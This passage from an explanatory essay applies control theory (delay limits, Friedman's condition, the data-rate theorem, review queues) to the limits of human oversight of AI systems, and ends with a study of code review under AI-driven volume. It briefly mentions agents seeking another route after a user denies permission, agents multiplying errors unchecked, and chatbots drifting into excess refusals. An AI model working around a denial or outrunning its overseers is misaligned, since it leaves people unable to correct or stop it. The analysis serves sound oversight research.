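If the measurements are one step old and S must be no more than 1% throughout the bandwidth, the bandwidth must be below 0.02 radians per step, which corresponds to a period of about 314 steps. With measurements two steps old, the period rises to about 700 steps. With daily measurements, these periods are about ten months and nearly two years. The limits are the same whether or not the corrector uses a prediction.

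Prediction is therefore most useful for changes that people already understand. An operator may know from experience how a chatbot will respond to a particular adjustment and can allow for it before the new figures arrive. Prediction is much weaker against a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before, which is often what oversight of AI is meant to catch.

### Friedman's condition

Bode's integral assumes a linear loop that always responds in the same way, and a committee seldom does. The economist Milton Friedman found a condition that does not depend on this assumption. His essay *The Effects of a Full-Employment Policy on Economic Stability*, in *Essays in Positive Economics* (1953), examines when a government's attempts to smooth out booms and slumps will succeed.

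Let X be the deviation of national income from its desired path without the policy, and Y the change that the policy causes. The actual deviation is X + Y, and its variance is

σ² = σ_X² + σ_Y² + 2ρ · σ_X · σ_Y

Here σ_X and σ_Y are the typical sizes (standard deviations) of the two parts, and ρ is the correlation between them. The policy makes income steadier only if this is less than σ_X², which requires

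ρ < −σ_Y / (2σ_X)

A policy reduces variance only if the correlation between its effect and the disturbance is below minus half the ratio of the policy's size to the disturbance's. A policy as large as the disturbance needs a correlation below −0.5, and if its timing is unrelated to the disturbance, it doubles the variance. A policy can push in the right direction more often than not and still increase the variance. With a correlation of −0.4, a policy as large as the disturbance raises the variance by 20%, while one half as large lowers it by 15%.

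Forder and Monnery (2019), in *Why Did Milton Friedman Win the Nobel Prize?*, consider this analysis Friedman's most important contribution to the study of stabilisation policy, but find that it has received relatively little notice since 1976. They suggest he was partly responsible, because he came to rely more on empirical arguments for fixed policy rules.

For a cyclical disturbance, the condition becomes a limit on the delay. Suppose the policy is an exact mirror image of the disturbance, except that it arrives τ late. If the cycle has period P, the correlation between the two is −cos(2πτ/P). This is below −0.5 only while the angle is less than 60 degrees, so the delay must be less than a sixth of the cycle. With a five-year business cycle, a full-strength policy helps only if it takes effect within ten months. Those ten months must cover both what economists call the inside lag, before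 the authorities act, and the outside lag, before their action affects the economy.

Weaker policies can work with somewhat longer delays, but as in the shower example, even the weakest must take effect within a quarter of the cycle, which is 15 months here.

The simple feedback loop breaks even when the drift has a period of 12τ, while the mirror-image policy breaks even at 6τ. The loop needs a slower drift because it builds up its correction gradually. At a period of 12τ, its total correction is exactly as large as the drift but arrives 2τ late, with τ coming from the delay itself and τ from the gradual build-up. In both cases, a full-strength correction stops helping when it arrives a sixth of a cycle late.

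Friedman also emphasised that the lags in economic policy vary, which makes matters worse. A full-strength policy with a fixed delay of a sixth of a cycle leaves the variance unchanged. If the delay is instead zero half the time and a third of a cycle the other half, its average is the same, but the correlation weakens from −0.5 to −0.25 and the policy raises the variance by 50%. An overseer whose response time is unpredictable should therefore make smaller corrections than one whose response time is constant and has the same average.

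### The excursion that no corrector can avoid

Many drifts are not cyclical. A deviation that grows at a steady rate v reaches vτ before the first correction takes effect, where τ is the loop delay. A corrector that learns of the drift only by observing it cannot stop the deviation from reaching that size. If an agent starts sending 30 mistaken emails a minute and its operator takes four minutes to notice and stop it, it will have sent 120. If the tolerance M is 20 emails, the operator has to stop the agent within 40 seconds, or someone has to limit it to five emails a minute beforehand. In general, the fastest steady drift that a corrector can keep within its tolerance is M/τ.

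The simple loop does worse than this minimum. With the cautious tuning described above, the deviation settles at about 1.9vτ for as long as the drift continues, because the bather turns the tap fast enough to cancel the drift only while the water is at the wrong temperature. The usual remedy is integral action, which keeps strengthening the correction while any deviation remains. Åström points out that if such a loop settles at all, it must settle with no deviation, because otherwise the correction would still be changing. Integral action can eventually remove the lasting error, but it cannot prevent the initial excursion of vτ.

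Some drifts, such as random walks, have no consistent direction. Each change in a random walk is independent of the previous ones, so some changes cancel out. If the typical change over one unit of time is σ, the typical change over a delay of τ units is σ√τ. At best, the corrector can cancel all changes that occurred more than one delay ago, so the remaining deviation is typically at least σ√τ. The simple loop with a 60-degree phase margin leaves about 1.3 times this minimum.

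A long delay therefore does less harm when the drift is random. Suppose a chatbot's excess refusals change by 2 per hundred requests each month and corrections take four months. If the changes are all in the same direction, the deviation reaches at least 8 per hundred. If they are random, its typical size is at least 4. Cutting the delay to one month would reduce both figures to 2, which is a quarter of the first and half of the second. Random drift occasionally produces much larger deviations, so a tolerance that must never be exceeded needs more room than the typical deviation.

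### Periodic review

So far we have assumed continuous monitoring, but auditors and boards usually check at intervals. If the checks are h apart and a correction takes effect τ after a check, a deviation that begins just after one check goes unseen for almost h, so the worst delay is h + τ. The average delay is τ + h/2 for deviations that begin at random times. A steady drift at rate v can reach v(h + τ) before the correction takes effect.

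A quarterly audit whose findings take a month to act on has a worst-case delay of four months. Auditing twice as often would shorten that by six weeks, compared with two weeks for acting on the findings twice as fast. More frequent audits help only if the auditors can finish each one before the next begins, because a backlog adds further delay. The average delay here is 2.5 months, so by the rule for the simple loop, the audit would reduce cyclical drifts only if their periods are longer than about 30 months.

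Checking at intervals can also make a fast variation look like a slower one, which is called aliasing. This happens when there are fewer than two checks in each cycle, and the checks can follow the variation only if there are more than two. Suppose a chatbot's refusals rise and fall every week because its users ask different things at weekends, and a reviewer looks at one day's figures every eight days. Each check falls one day later in the week than the last, so the figures appear to rise and fall once every eight weeks. If the reviewer checks every Monday instead, the weekly pattern looks like a constant error.

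The reviewer may then correct a slow drift that doesn't exist and create a real one. Reducing the delay does not help, because the figures themselves are misleading. It is better to average all the days since the previous check. In this example, averaging over eight days reduces the false swing to about 12% of its size, and averaging over exactly seven days removes it. A seven-day average adds about three and a half days of delay. A reviewer who cannot collect all the figures can choose the days at random, so that a regular pattern shows up as noise instead of a convincing trend.

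## Deviations that grow by themselves

A deviation grows by itself when its size determines how fast it increases. Suppose a company retrains a video recommendation system every day on its users' clicks. If the system shows slightly too many videos on one topic, people click on more of them, and the next version shows more still. If it shows too few, the shortfall grows in the same way. Computer worms and epidemics also compound, and some deviations of AI systems may too.

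Adding a delayed correction to the equation for growth gives

dx/dt = p · x(t) − k · x(t − τ)

Suppose the excess of videos grows at a rate p of 0.1 per day, doubling about once a week. If the staff had up-to-date figures, any gain k above 0.1 per day would shrink the excess. With delayed figures, the gain has a ceiling as well as a floor. If it is too low, the staff remove less than growth adds, and if it is too high, their late corrections cause wider and wider swings, as in the shower.

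At the ceiling the deviation swings for ever at the same size. Substituting x = cos(ωt) into the equation shows that this happens when p = k · cos(ωτ) and ω = k · sin(ωτ). Solving these two conditions for several delays gives the following ranges:

| Delay | pτ | Gains that hold the deviation, per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.1 | 0.10 to 1.5 |
| 3.3 days | 0.33 | 0.10 to 0.41 |
| 5 days | 0.5 | 0.10 to 0.25 |
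| 9 days | 0.9 | 0.100 to 0.117 |
| 10 days or more | 1 or more | None |

The range closes at a growth-delay product pτ of exactly 1. To see why, take a gain only just above p, so that the deviation changes slowly. Its value one delay ago was then about x − τ · dx/dt, and the equation becomes

(1 − pτ) · dx/dt ≈ −(k − p) · x

The deviation shrinks if pτ, the product of its growth rate and the loop delay, is below 1. If pτ is above 1, the deviation grows, because it increases by more during the delay than the small surplus of correction can remove. A higher gain doesn't help, because the maximum stable gain has already fallen to the minimum needed to counter the growth.

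When a deviation grows by itself, its growth rate sets a minimum strength for the correction, and the delay sets a maximum. A deviation that stays the same size has no such minimum, so a corrector can remove it after any delay by acting gently enough.

### Three limits on the growth-delay product

A corrector can do better by responding to the trend as well as the size of the deviation. The correction is then −k · (x + D · dx/dt), measured one delay ago, where D is the weight given to the trend. The same approximation gives the condition pτ < 1 + pD. But kD has to stay below 1, because otherwise any sudden change in the trend would return after each delay at full strength or more. Since k is at least p, pD is also below 1, so pτ must be below 2.

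*Classical Stability Margins by PID Control* (2023) finds the same doubling in the phase margin. For a system with a single growing mode, proportional correction gives a margin of at most 90 degrees, and adding a response to the trend raises that limit to 180. Integral action changes neither limit.

Middleton and Miller prove that 2 is the limit for the much larger class of linear time-invariant controllers. The response of such a controller is proportional to its input and follows the same rule at all times, however complicated the rule. If deviations grow at a rate p, no controller in this class can keep the loop stable at every delay from zero up to 2/p.

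The proof replaces the delay with a simpler function that shifts the phase of each wave without changing its size. For one setting of this function, the growing deviation disappears from the loop's response, so the controller cannot stabilise it. A real delay can have the same effect. For every controller, there is some frequency ω at which a delay of (2/ω) · arctan(ω/p) makes the loop unstable, and this delay is always shorter than 2/p.

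In doublings, the limits are as follows:

| Limit on pτ | Doublings within the delay | Longest delay if p is 0.1 per day | What the limit assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.48 | 3.3 days | The loop should work well despite moderate errors |
| 1 | 1.44 | 10 days | The correction is proportional to the old deviation |
| 2 | 2.89 | 20 days | The controller is linear and time-invariant, and must also work at every shorter delay |

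The value of 0.33 is Åström's design rule for a robust loop, so a loop that breaks it may still be stable. In the table of gains, at a pτ of 0.33, any gain between 1 and about 4 times the growth rate stops the deviation from growing, so a corrector who aims for twice the growth rate can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. At a pτ of 0.9, an error of about 8% is enough to lose control. Institutions rarely know the strength of their own corrections that accurately, so the strictest limit is usually the relevant one for them.

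Loops near the limit of 2 are even more fragile. Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist note in *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation* that a controller can come as close to this limit as its designer likes if the system has a single steadily growing mode. But in Middleton and Miller's worked example, the controllers that came closest had very poor gain margins, so a small change in the strength of the correction would have made the loop unstable. Middleton and Miller do not intend these controllers for practical use.

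The limit is a little looser for deviations that swing as they grow. Ringh and colleagues describe the growing mode by a complex pole of size r and angle θ, and give the upper bound on the delay as

(1/r) · (π · sin θ + 2 · max{cos θ, θ · sin θ})

When θ is zero, r equals the growth rate p, and the bound is 2/p. When θ is 45 degrees, p is 0.71r and the bound is 3.64/r, so pτ can be at most about 2.6. The exact limit is unknown for most systems with several growing modes. Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist (2019), in *An analytic interpolation approach to stability margins with emphasis on time delay*, call finding it an open problem.

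The limit is tighter if a correction first moves the measurement the wrong way, as it does on a bicycle steered by its rear wheel. In his slides, Åström describes a rear-steered motorcycle that the US Department of Transportation commissioned. It was meant to be safe, but nobody could ride it. The closer the speed of the wrong-way response is to the growth rate, the less delay the loop can tolerate, and when the two are equal it can tolerate none.

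### Predicting a growing deviation

Middleton and Miller's theorem applies to a controller that must handle a range of delays. A controller that knows the delay and the growth rate exactly can in principle keep a deviation under control at any delay by predicting its current size.

In 1957, the engineer Otto Smith proposed the best-known method of compensating for delay. The Smith predictor uses a model to estimate the present deviation and corrects it as though there were no delay. When the measurement arrives, the predictor compares it with the model's estimate for the same moment and adjusts for the difference. The original method fails for deviations that grow by themselves, because the model runs alongside the real system and any small mismatch between them grows too. For these deviations, engineers use modified versions that restart the calculation from each new measurement.

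In the video example, suppose the latest figures are a week old and show 3 excess videos per hundred. The excess doubles in a week, so without corrections it would now be about 6. If changes the staff have made since then have removed 4, they should plan for an excess of about 2. A simple proportional rule would respond to the old figure of 3 and ignore those changes.

The theorem implies that if such a predictor holds a deviation with a growth rate of 0.1 per day at a delay of 30 days, it must fail at some shorter delay, below 20 days. Faster reporting could therefore destabilise the loop if nobody told the forecasters about the shorter delay.

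Prediction also magnifies errors. An error of 1 in the week-old figure becomes an error of 2 in the estimate of today's excess. Leong and Doyle prove in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (2016) that no linear controller can avoid this. To hold a deviation that grows at a rate p, the loop as a whole has to respond at full strength to a signal growing at that rate. A measurement delayed by τ is smaller than the present value by a factor of e^(pτ), so the rest of the loop has to multiply it by e^(pτ). The loop therefore amplifies measurement errors by at least this factor at some frequency. Åström gives the same minimum for the peak of the sensitivity function S.

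A deviation grows by a factor of e^(pτ) during one delay, so the minimum amplification is 2 raised to the number of doublings within the delay. Åström also shows that a controller is certain to tolerate a relative error in its model only if the error is smaller than 1 divided by this amplification. The last column of the table gives the error that can destabilise even the best loop if it occurs at the most sensitive frequency.

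| Doublings within the delay | pτ | Peak amplification, at least | Model error that can destabilise the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 2.08 | 8 | 12.5% |
| 10 | 6.93 | 1,024 | 0.1% |

If a deviation doubles once during the delay, the corrector can tolerate ordinary mistakes. If it doubles three times, the corrector needs a good model and accurate measurements. If it doubles ten times, prediction works in theory but not in practice, because small errors in the growth rate matter too much. For example, if the true growth rate is 10% higher than the corrector believes, the deviation doubles eleven times instead of ten, and the forecast is half the true value.

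A controller can also exceed the limit of 2 by changing its rule over time. Middleton and Miller cite earlier work by Miller and Daniel Davison showing that a controller whose rule varies on a repeating schedule can have as large a delay margin as desired. According to Ringh and colleagues, the designer has to choose the largest delay in advance, but it can be any size. The controller still can't respond to a disturbance before it has information about it, so each new disturbance grows by a factor of e^(pτ) before the first response takes effect. If the delay is long enough for ten doublings, a disturbance of 1 grows to 1,024, and the loop is useful only if the system can survive that.

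### Balancing a stick

Stick balancing is a convenient test of these limits because changing the stick changes the growth rate. The lean grows at a rate √(g/ℓ), so shorter sticks fall faster. The stick's weight hardly matters. Leong and Doyle calculate that a 20-kilogram gym bar would be no harder to keep upright than a light stick, though it would tire the person holding it.

Åström's rule requires τ · √(g/ℓ) to be below 0.33, so ℓ must be above about 90τ², which he rounds to 100τ². A neural lag of 0.07 seconds then gives his minimum of half a metre.

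Stein reaches a similar length from Bode's integral without using a delay at all. For a deviation that grows at a rate p, the integral of ln S is πp instead of zero. Stein assumes that a person spreads the resulting amplification as evenly as possible over the available bandwidth Ω of about 2 cycles per second, or 12.6 radians per second. The lowest possible peak of S is then

S = e^(πp/Ω)

He finds that this rises sharply for sticks shorter than about a foot and a half, or 46 centimetres. Any small imperfection in the person's movements can then make the loop unstable.

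Leong and Doyle use a much longer delay than Åström: 0.3 seconds, which they take as typical for the whole path from eye to hand. Most of that delay is visual processing. The table compares their minimum for the amplification of measurement errors with Stein's minimum for S, for a stick with its mass concentrated at the tip.

| Length of stick | Doubling time of the lean | Error amplification with a 0.3-second delay, at least | Peak of S with a 2-cycle bandwidth, at least |
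|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 0.31 s | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 1 m | 0.22 s | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 m | 0.16 s | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| 0.25 m | 0.11 s | 6.5 | 4.8 |
| 0.1 m | 0.07 s | 20 | 12 |

Both measures agree with common experience that long sticks are easy to balance and very short ones are impossible, but neither gives an exact length at which balancing fails. The agreement between Åström's half metre and Stein's foot and a half is partly luck, since Åström's figure depends on the delay he chose. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, his rule would require a stick about eight metres long, yet people can balance one-metre sticks. Either the delay that matters is shorter than 0.3 seconds or people manage with a loop that an engineer would reject as too fragile. The second explanation fits the continual wobble of 1 to 2 cycles per second that Leong and Doyle mention from experiments. Middleton and Miller's limit for a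 0.3-second delay rules out only sticks shorter than about 22 centimetres.

Balancing a stick is also harder if the person watches a point below its effective tip, because that point can look almost still while the stick is tipping. Leong and Doyle's formula implies that looking halfway up the stick, instead of at the tip, multiplies the minimum amplification by 5.8. Lengthening the delay by two and a half times the time a deviation takes to double would be as bad. A corrector may therefore gain more from a better measurement than from a faster reaction.

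### Unstable aircraft

The same calculation applies to the X-29, the research aircraft in Stein's simulation. Its deviations grew at up to 6 per second, about as fast as the lean of a one-foot stick, and Stein put its available bandwidth at 40 radians per second. He calculated from these figures and the designers' performance goals that S would peak at about 1.75 or higher, and that the phase margin could not reach the 45 degrees that military specifications required. Several design teams had argued for years over why they could not reach 45 degrees. The X-29 flew with a margin of about 35 degrees after officials relaxed the requirement. Stein concluded that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the growth rate.

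Grauer, in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, checked this analysis against detailed NASA models. In the models of the normal control system, the peak of S rose from 1.3 to 2.7 as the growth rate rose from 1.5 to 5.1 per second, which supports Stein's main point. Grauer also accepted the figure of 40 radians per second, but attributed it mainly to the actuators and the control law, whereas Stein had attributed it to the bending of the airframe and the speed of the computers. The control law had raised the available bandwidth from about 25 to 40 radians per second by responding to trends.

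A better rule can therefore increase the available bandwidth somewhat, although Stein held that the hardware alone sets it. Grauer also applied the method to the X-59, a newer supersonic aircraft, and found it useful for understanding the problem but too imprecise for design.

### Limited corrections

All these limits assume that the corrector can act as strongly as the rule requires. In practice its strength always has a maximum, and a growing deviation can require more than that. If the strongest possible correction removes U per unit of time, a deviation larger than U/p grows faster than the correction can reduce it.

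Suppose AI agents copy a mistaken entry from one database record to another, so that without repairs the number of bad records doubles every day, and staff can repair 50 records a day. The staff can reduce the number only if it is below 72 when they start, because above that level copying adds bad records faster than they can repair them. Copying adds records at a rate of about 42 a day when there are 60 bad records, and about 55 a day when there are 80. If the repairs start three days late, the number will have grown eightfold by then, so the staff can recover only if there were fewer than 9 bad records at the beginning.

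A control loop that corrects a self-growing deviation may recover from every small disturbance and still fail completely after a large one, as the simulated X-29 did. Stein calls this local stability.

His most serious example is the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant. At low power, the reactor's design let steam in the cooling tubes strengthen the nuclear reaction, which produced more steam. The operating rules therefore prohibited running the reactor for sustained periods below 700 megawatts of thermal power. On the night of the accident, it was running at 200 megawatts for a test, and the operators had withdrawn nearly all its control rods and disabled several automatic shutdown circuits. When they cut the steam supply to a turbine, steam built up in the reactor and its power began to rise. The automatic controller inserted the available rods at full speed, but they moved too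 slowly and had too little effect. Power reached an estimated 100 times the reactor's rated capacity.

From the recorded power, Stein estimates a growth rate of 1.5 to 2 per second, or a doubling time of 0.35 to 0.46 seconds. A ten-foot broomstick falls about as fast, and people can balance one. He warns that his account is simplified and based on a seminar about the accident. If he is right, the limited strength and speed of the rods mattered more than the growth rate alone. He also argues that the shutdown circuits could have saved the plant if they had still been on, even after most of the operators' mistakes.

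### Holding a deviation and stopping it

A shutdown circuit has an easier task than a controller because it only has to end the reaction before the power becomes dangerous, not keep the reactor at a chosen power. For any growing deviation, we can ask separately whether a loop can hold it near zero indefinitely and whether a single intervention can stop it before it exceeds the tolerance M.

If the deviation starts at x₀ and doubles n times before the stop takes effect, it reaches x₀ · 2^n. The stop is therefore in time if the delay contains no more than

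n = log₂(M/x₀)

doublings. In the database example, suppose the organisation can tolerate 1,000 bad records and the error starts in a single record. The stop can then take almost ten doublings. If the number doubles every hour and it takes eight hours to notice the problem and halt the agents, there will be 256 bad records. At a pτ of 5.5, the same staff could not hold such a deviation by gradual adjustment, since the limit for linear time-invariant controllers is 2. They can still stop it in time.

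Making the tolerance ten times as large adds only 3.3 doublings to the allowance, and halving the initial error adds one. Halving the growth rate doubles the time available, so it gains more time than either change when the allowance is large.

People often cannot see a deviation until it reaches a certain size, which uses up part of the allowance. If nobody can distinguish the bad records from ordinary mistakes until there are 100 of them, 6.6 of the ten doublings have passed. That leaves 3.3 doublings, or about three hours and twenty minutes, to understand the problem and act. A more sensitive alarm would give people more time but would also cause more false alarms, which matters if each stop is expensive.

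A stop is decisive only if the system has a safe state to stop in and the stop is complete. An agent can usually halt with its files as they are, and a reactor can shut down if its cooling continues, but an unstable aircraft has no safe way to stop in flight. Stein points out that if the aircraft's controller fails, the pilot has to eject. A stop that misses one bad record in eight only delays the problem, because after three doublings there are as many bad records as before.

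A loop that holds a deviation must also meet the condition for a stop, because each new disturbance grows uncorrected for one delay. Even in a stable loop with a pτ of 0.33, a disturbance grows by 39% in that time, which takes it past the tolerance if it was already close.

### The fastest deviation a corrector can track

The table below combines these results with the earlier limits for drifts that do not compound, which were M/τ for a steady drift and a typical deviation of at least σ√τ for a random one. It allows a typical deviation of M/3, so that a random drift that follows a bell curve exceeds the tolerance only about 0.3% of the time.

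For compounding growth, the table gives the shortest doubling time the corrector can handle. Under Åström's rule, holding the deviation requires a doubling time of at least 2.1 times the delay. The figures for a single stop are based on a deviation that starts at a thousandth of M and so reaches M after about ten doublings.

A sudden jump larger than M exceeds the tolerance before the corrector can act, so a shorter delay only reduces how long the harm lasts. The only protection is to prevent the jump, for example by requiring approval in advance. Jumps no larger than M are tolerable one at a time, but they may add up if a second arrives before the corrector has removed the first. The table therefore allows one jump per delay.

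All the figures are best cases, for a corrector who measures continuously and makes no mistakes.

| Kind of deviation | Fastest the corrector can track | Delay of 10 seconds | Delay of 1 hour | Delay of 1 day | Delay of 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady drift | Change per day | 8,640 M | 24 M | 1 M | 0.07 M |
| Random drift | Typical change in one day | 31 M | 1.6 M | 0.33 M | 0.09 M |
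| Compounding growth, held near zero | Shortest doubling time | 21 seconds | 2.1 hours | 2.1 days | 29 days |
| Compounding growth, stopped once | Shortest doubling time | 1 second | 6 minutes | 2.4 hours | 34 hours |
| Sudden jumps of size M or less | Number of jumps | One every 10 seconds | One an hour | One a day | One every 2 weeks |
| Sudden jump larger than M | None | None | None | None | None |

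## How much a reviewer can process

The limits in the previous section assume a corrector who sees everything the controlled system does, but human reviewers see only what they have time to read. Throughput, the number of items a reviewer can judge per hour, is separate from how soon they judge each one. An operator who answers every alert within a minute has a short delay, but may miss most problems if only one agent in fifty sends alerts. An auditor who reads every log misses less, but may find a problem a month after it happens.

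### The data-rate theorem

The data-rate theorem gives the minimum information a corrector needs to keep a compounding deviation within bounds. If the deviation grows by a factor of a at each step and the corrector receives one report per step, the reports must carry more than log₂ a bits per step. One bit can distinguish two equally likely possibilities.

According to *Rate-cost tradeoffs in control* (2016), the first such results covered a single growing deviation. Tatikonda and Mitter extended them in 2004 to systems with several growing deviations and disturbances of limited size. That year, Nair and Evans showed that the same minimum applies when disturbances can be any size, if "holding" a deviation means keeping its average square finite.

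The minimum follows from a counting argument. Suppose the corrector knows only that the deviation lies in a range of width w. One step of growth stretches that range to a·w, and a report of R bits then narrows it to a·w/2^R by picking out one of 2^R equal parts. The corrector cannot cancel what it does not know, so the range must not keep widening, which requires 2^R to exceed a. If a is 2 and new disturbances add one unit of uncertainty per step, the range widens by one unit per step forever with one-bit reports, settles at 2 units with two-bit reports, and settles at about 1.33 units with three-bit reports.

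Since log₂ a is the number of doublings in a step, the corrector needs more than one bit of relevant information per doubling. A deviation that doubles every hour needs more than 24 bits a day. A page of text carries thousands of bits, but most of them have nothing to do with the deviation. The requirements add up across independent faults, so if a thousand agents could each develop one that doubles hourly, their overseers would need more than a thousand relevant bits an hour. The theorem sets no minimum for deviations that stay the same size or die away.

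The theorem sets a minimum rate of information but doesn't limit its age, so a delay leaves the minimum unchanged. The basic theorem assumes a linear system and error-free reports. According to *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019), the same formula covers holding a nonlinear system near one point, but keeping it within a region, or stabilising it from any starting point, is a fundamentally different problem. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* shows that when any report may contain an error, very large deviations remain much more likely than under a bell curve, even if the reports carry enough bits on average. Ashby's law of requisite variety, an older and related result, requires a regulator's responses to match the variety of the disturbances, as Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) put it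 in *The CASE Framework*.

### What a yes-or-no approval can carry

A reviewer who can only approve or reject an action conveys at most one bit per decision, and conveys a full bit only if both answers are equally likely. If the reviewer approves 95% of actions, each decision conveys at most 0.29 bits on average. At 99%, the average is at most 0.08 bits, and a reviewer who always approves conveys no information.

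The reviewer's mistakes further reduce the information in each decision. Suppose one action in twenty is harmful, and the reviewer rejects half of the harmful actions and 2% of the harmless ones. Each decision carries about 0.08 bits about whether the action was harmful, so it takes about 13 decisions to convey one bit. To keep a deviation that doubles every hour bounded, the reviewer would have to make more than 13 such decisions an hour, all of them about that deviation.

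Reviewers may not agree on what is harmful. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled 125 actions by AI agents as risky or safe. Their agreement score was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

The reviewer also needs information before answering. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a permission prompt for the command "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

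A rejection may achieve less than the reviewer expects. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that agents are designed to look for another way after a user denies permission, and an agent can't learn from a bare "no" what was wrong with its first attempt. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes interfaces that let users say more, by approving a whole plan, reviewing file changes side by side, or granting a specific extra permission. A reviewer who can edit a plan can convey far more than one bit, though editing takes longer than clicking a button.

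### Looks that arrive at random

Reviewers often look at a system only some of the time. Sinopoli and colleagues (2004) studied a case in which each step brings a measurement with probability q, regardless of what happened before. For a deviation that grows by a factor a per step, the average squared error in the corrector's estimate stays finite only if

q > 1 − 1/a²

Each missed look multiplies the squared error by a², and the chance of missing n looks in a row is (1 − q)^n. Longer gaps therefore contribute less only if (1 − q) · a² is below 1. If the deviation doubles in each step, a is 2, so looks must arrive in more than three quarters of the steps.

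If the reviewer looked at only half of the steps, chosen at random, they would usually catch the deviation early, but rare long gaps between looks would account for most of the average squared error. The chance of missing ten steps in a row is about one in a thousand, but such a gap would multiply the squared error by about a million.

Minero, Franceschetti and colleagues (2009), in *Data Rate Theorem for Stabilization Over Time-Varying Feedback Channels*, connect this threshold to the data-rate theorem by treating each successful look as a report with unlimited bits. Their condition is stricter when reports carry fewer bits. If a deviation doubles in each step and each report carries two bits, looks must succeed in more than 80% of steps, which averages more than 1.6 bits per step. A steady rate of just over 1 bit per step would also be enough.

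The threshold depends on how much the deviation grows between opportunities to look, so people don't always have to check three quarters of what an AI system does. If the deviation grows by 1% per step, a reviewer needs a look in only about 2% of the steps. The formula also assumes that each look reveals the whole deviation, whereas most spot checks sample separate items. If the mistakes in those items don't spread or compound, checking 5% of the items finds about 5% of the mistakes.

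Sampling can work better than the formula implies when a mistake spreads by being copied, because each copy is another chance to find it. Suppose there is one bad record on the first day and the number doubles daily. A reviewer checks a random 10% of all records each day and recognises any bad record in the sample. The chance of having found at least one is 79% after four days and 96% after five. By the fifth day there are 16 bad records, and any that the reviewer missed still have to be found.

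Regular looks also avoid long gaps. If a deviation doubles at each step and the reviewer looks at every second step, it grows only fourfold between looks, even though half of the steps go unseen. A regular schedule conflicts with the earlier advice to choose days at random so that a regular pattern doesn't mislead the reviewer. A compromise is to look on one random day each week, which keeps every gap under two weeks.

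### How load becomes delay

A reviewer with limited throughput also adds delay, because items wait for attention. Suppose requests arrive at random times, one person handles them in order, and reviews take six minutes on average but vary randomly in length. The load is the fraction of the reviewer's time that the incoming work requires. A new request has to wait for those ahead of it and then for its own review, which gives

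average time in the system = average review time ÷ (1 − load)

The last column of the table applies Åström's rule from the previous section, that the doubling time should be at least 2.1 times the delay. It assumes no other source of delay.

| Load | Requests per hour | Average time until the decision | Shortest doubling time the loop can robustly hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 12 minutes | 25 minutes |
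| 80% | 8 | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| 90% | 9 | 1 hour | 2.1 hours |
| 99% | 9.9 | 10 hours | 21 hours |

Raising the load from 90% to 99% adds 10% more work but makes the average delay ten times as long. At high load, a chance cluster of requests clears slowly because the reviewer has almost no spare time. These are long-run averages, and a queue at 99% load can take many weeks to reach its average. If every review took exactly six minutes, the average delay at 90% load would fall from an hour to 33 minutes but still rise steeply as the load approached 100%.

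Above full load, the average wait never settles. If 20 requests arrive each hour and the reviewer can handle 10, an eight-hour day ends with 80 requests waiting, which is eight hours of work. After five such days, the backlog is 40 hours of work. The loop's delay grows for as long as the overload lasts, so the reviewer eventually becomes too slow to correct even a slowly growing deviation. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures that can arise when AI agents interact.

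### Code review after a company doubled its output

A team with more work than it can review can let the queue grow, skip some items or read them less carefully. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that all three happened at one software company. The study analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before merging it into the product.

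In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI tools to double merged pull requests per engineer. Among the 564 developers active for at least three months, the average number of merged pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. He and his colleagues attribute only part of this increase to AI. Their main estimate of its effect within each developer is a factor of 1.46.

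The total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. Reviews changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by another person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
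| Merged | 91% | 85% |

If these shares and the growth in volume are measured from the same starting point, the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose about 1.7-fold, only slightly more than the number of reviewers did. The number that no second person reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved about twice as many without comment as before. This suggests that each person's capacity for careful review hardly changed.

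Pull requests that received a written human comment also took longer to finish. Before the rise in volume, 90% of them were finished within about 63 hours. The time needed to finish 90% peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. For all pull requests, it peaked at 66 hours and then fell, but He and colleagues explain that it fell because more pull requests bypassed careful human review.

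Despite all this, the usual signs of quality barely moved. The merge rate fell by only six percentage points, and the share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change declined slightly. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix within a week of merging an AI-written pull request than after merging any other pull request. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they seem to have been busier overall.

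These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. AI-written code may have been good enough, the AI reviewers may have caught the worst faults, or human review may never have prevented many of the faults that lead to reverts.

Merge and revert rates are weaker evidence about faults that nobody noticed. The merge rate measures how often reviewers accept changes, so it can stay high because reviewers have become more lenient. People revert a faulty change only after someone discovers the problem. If 2% of changes are faulty and people discover half of them, 1% of changes are reverted. If 4% are faulty and people discover a quarter, the revert rate is the same, but three times as many faults remain. He and colleagues also warn that the rates miss incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain, and that the company's label for AI-written changes may select for safer ones.

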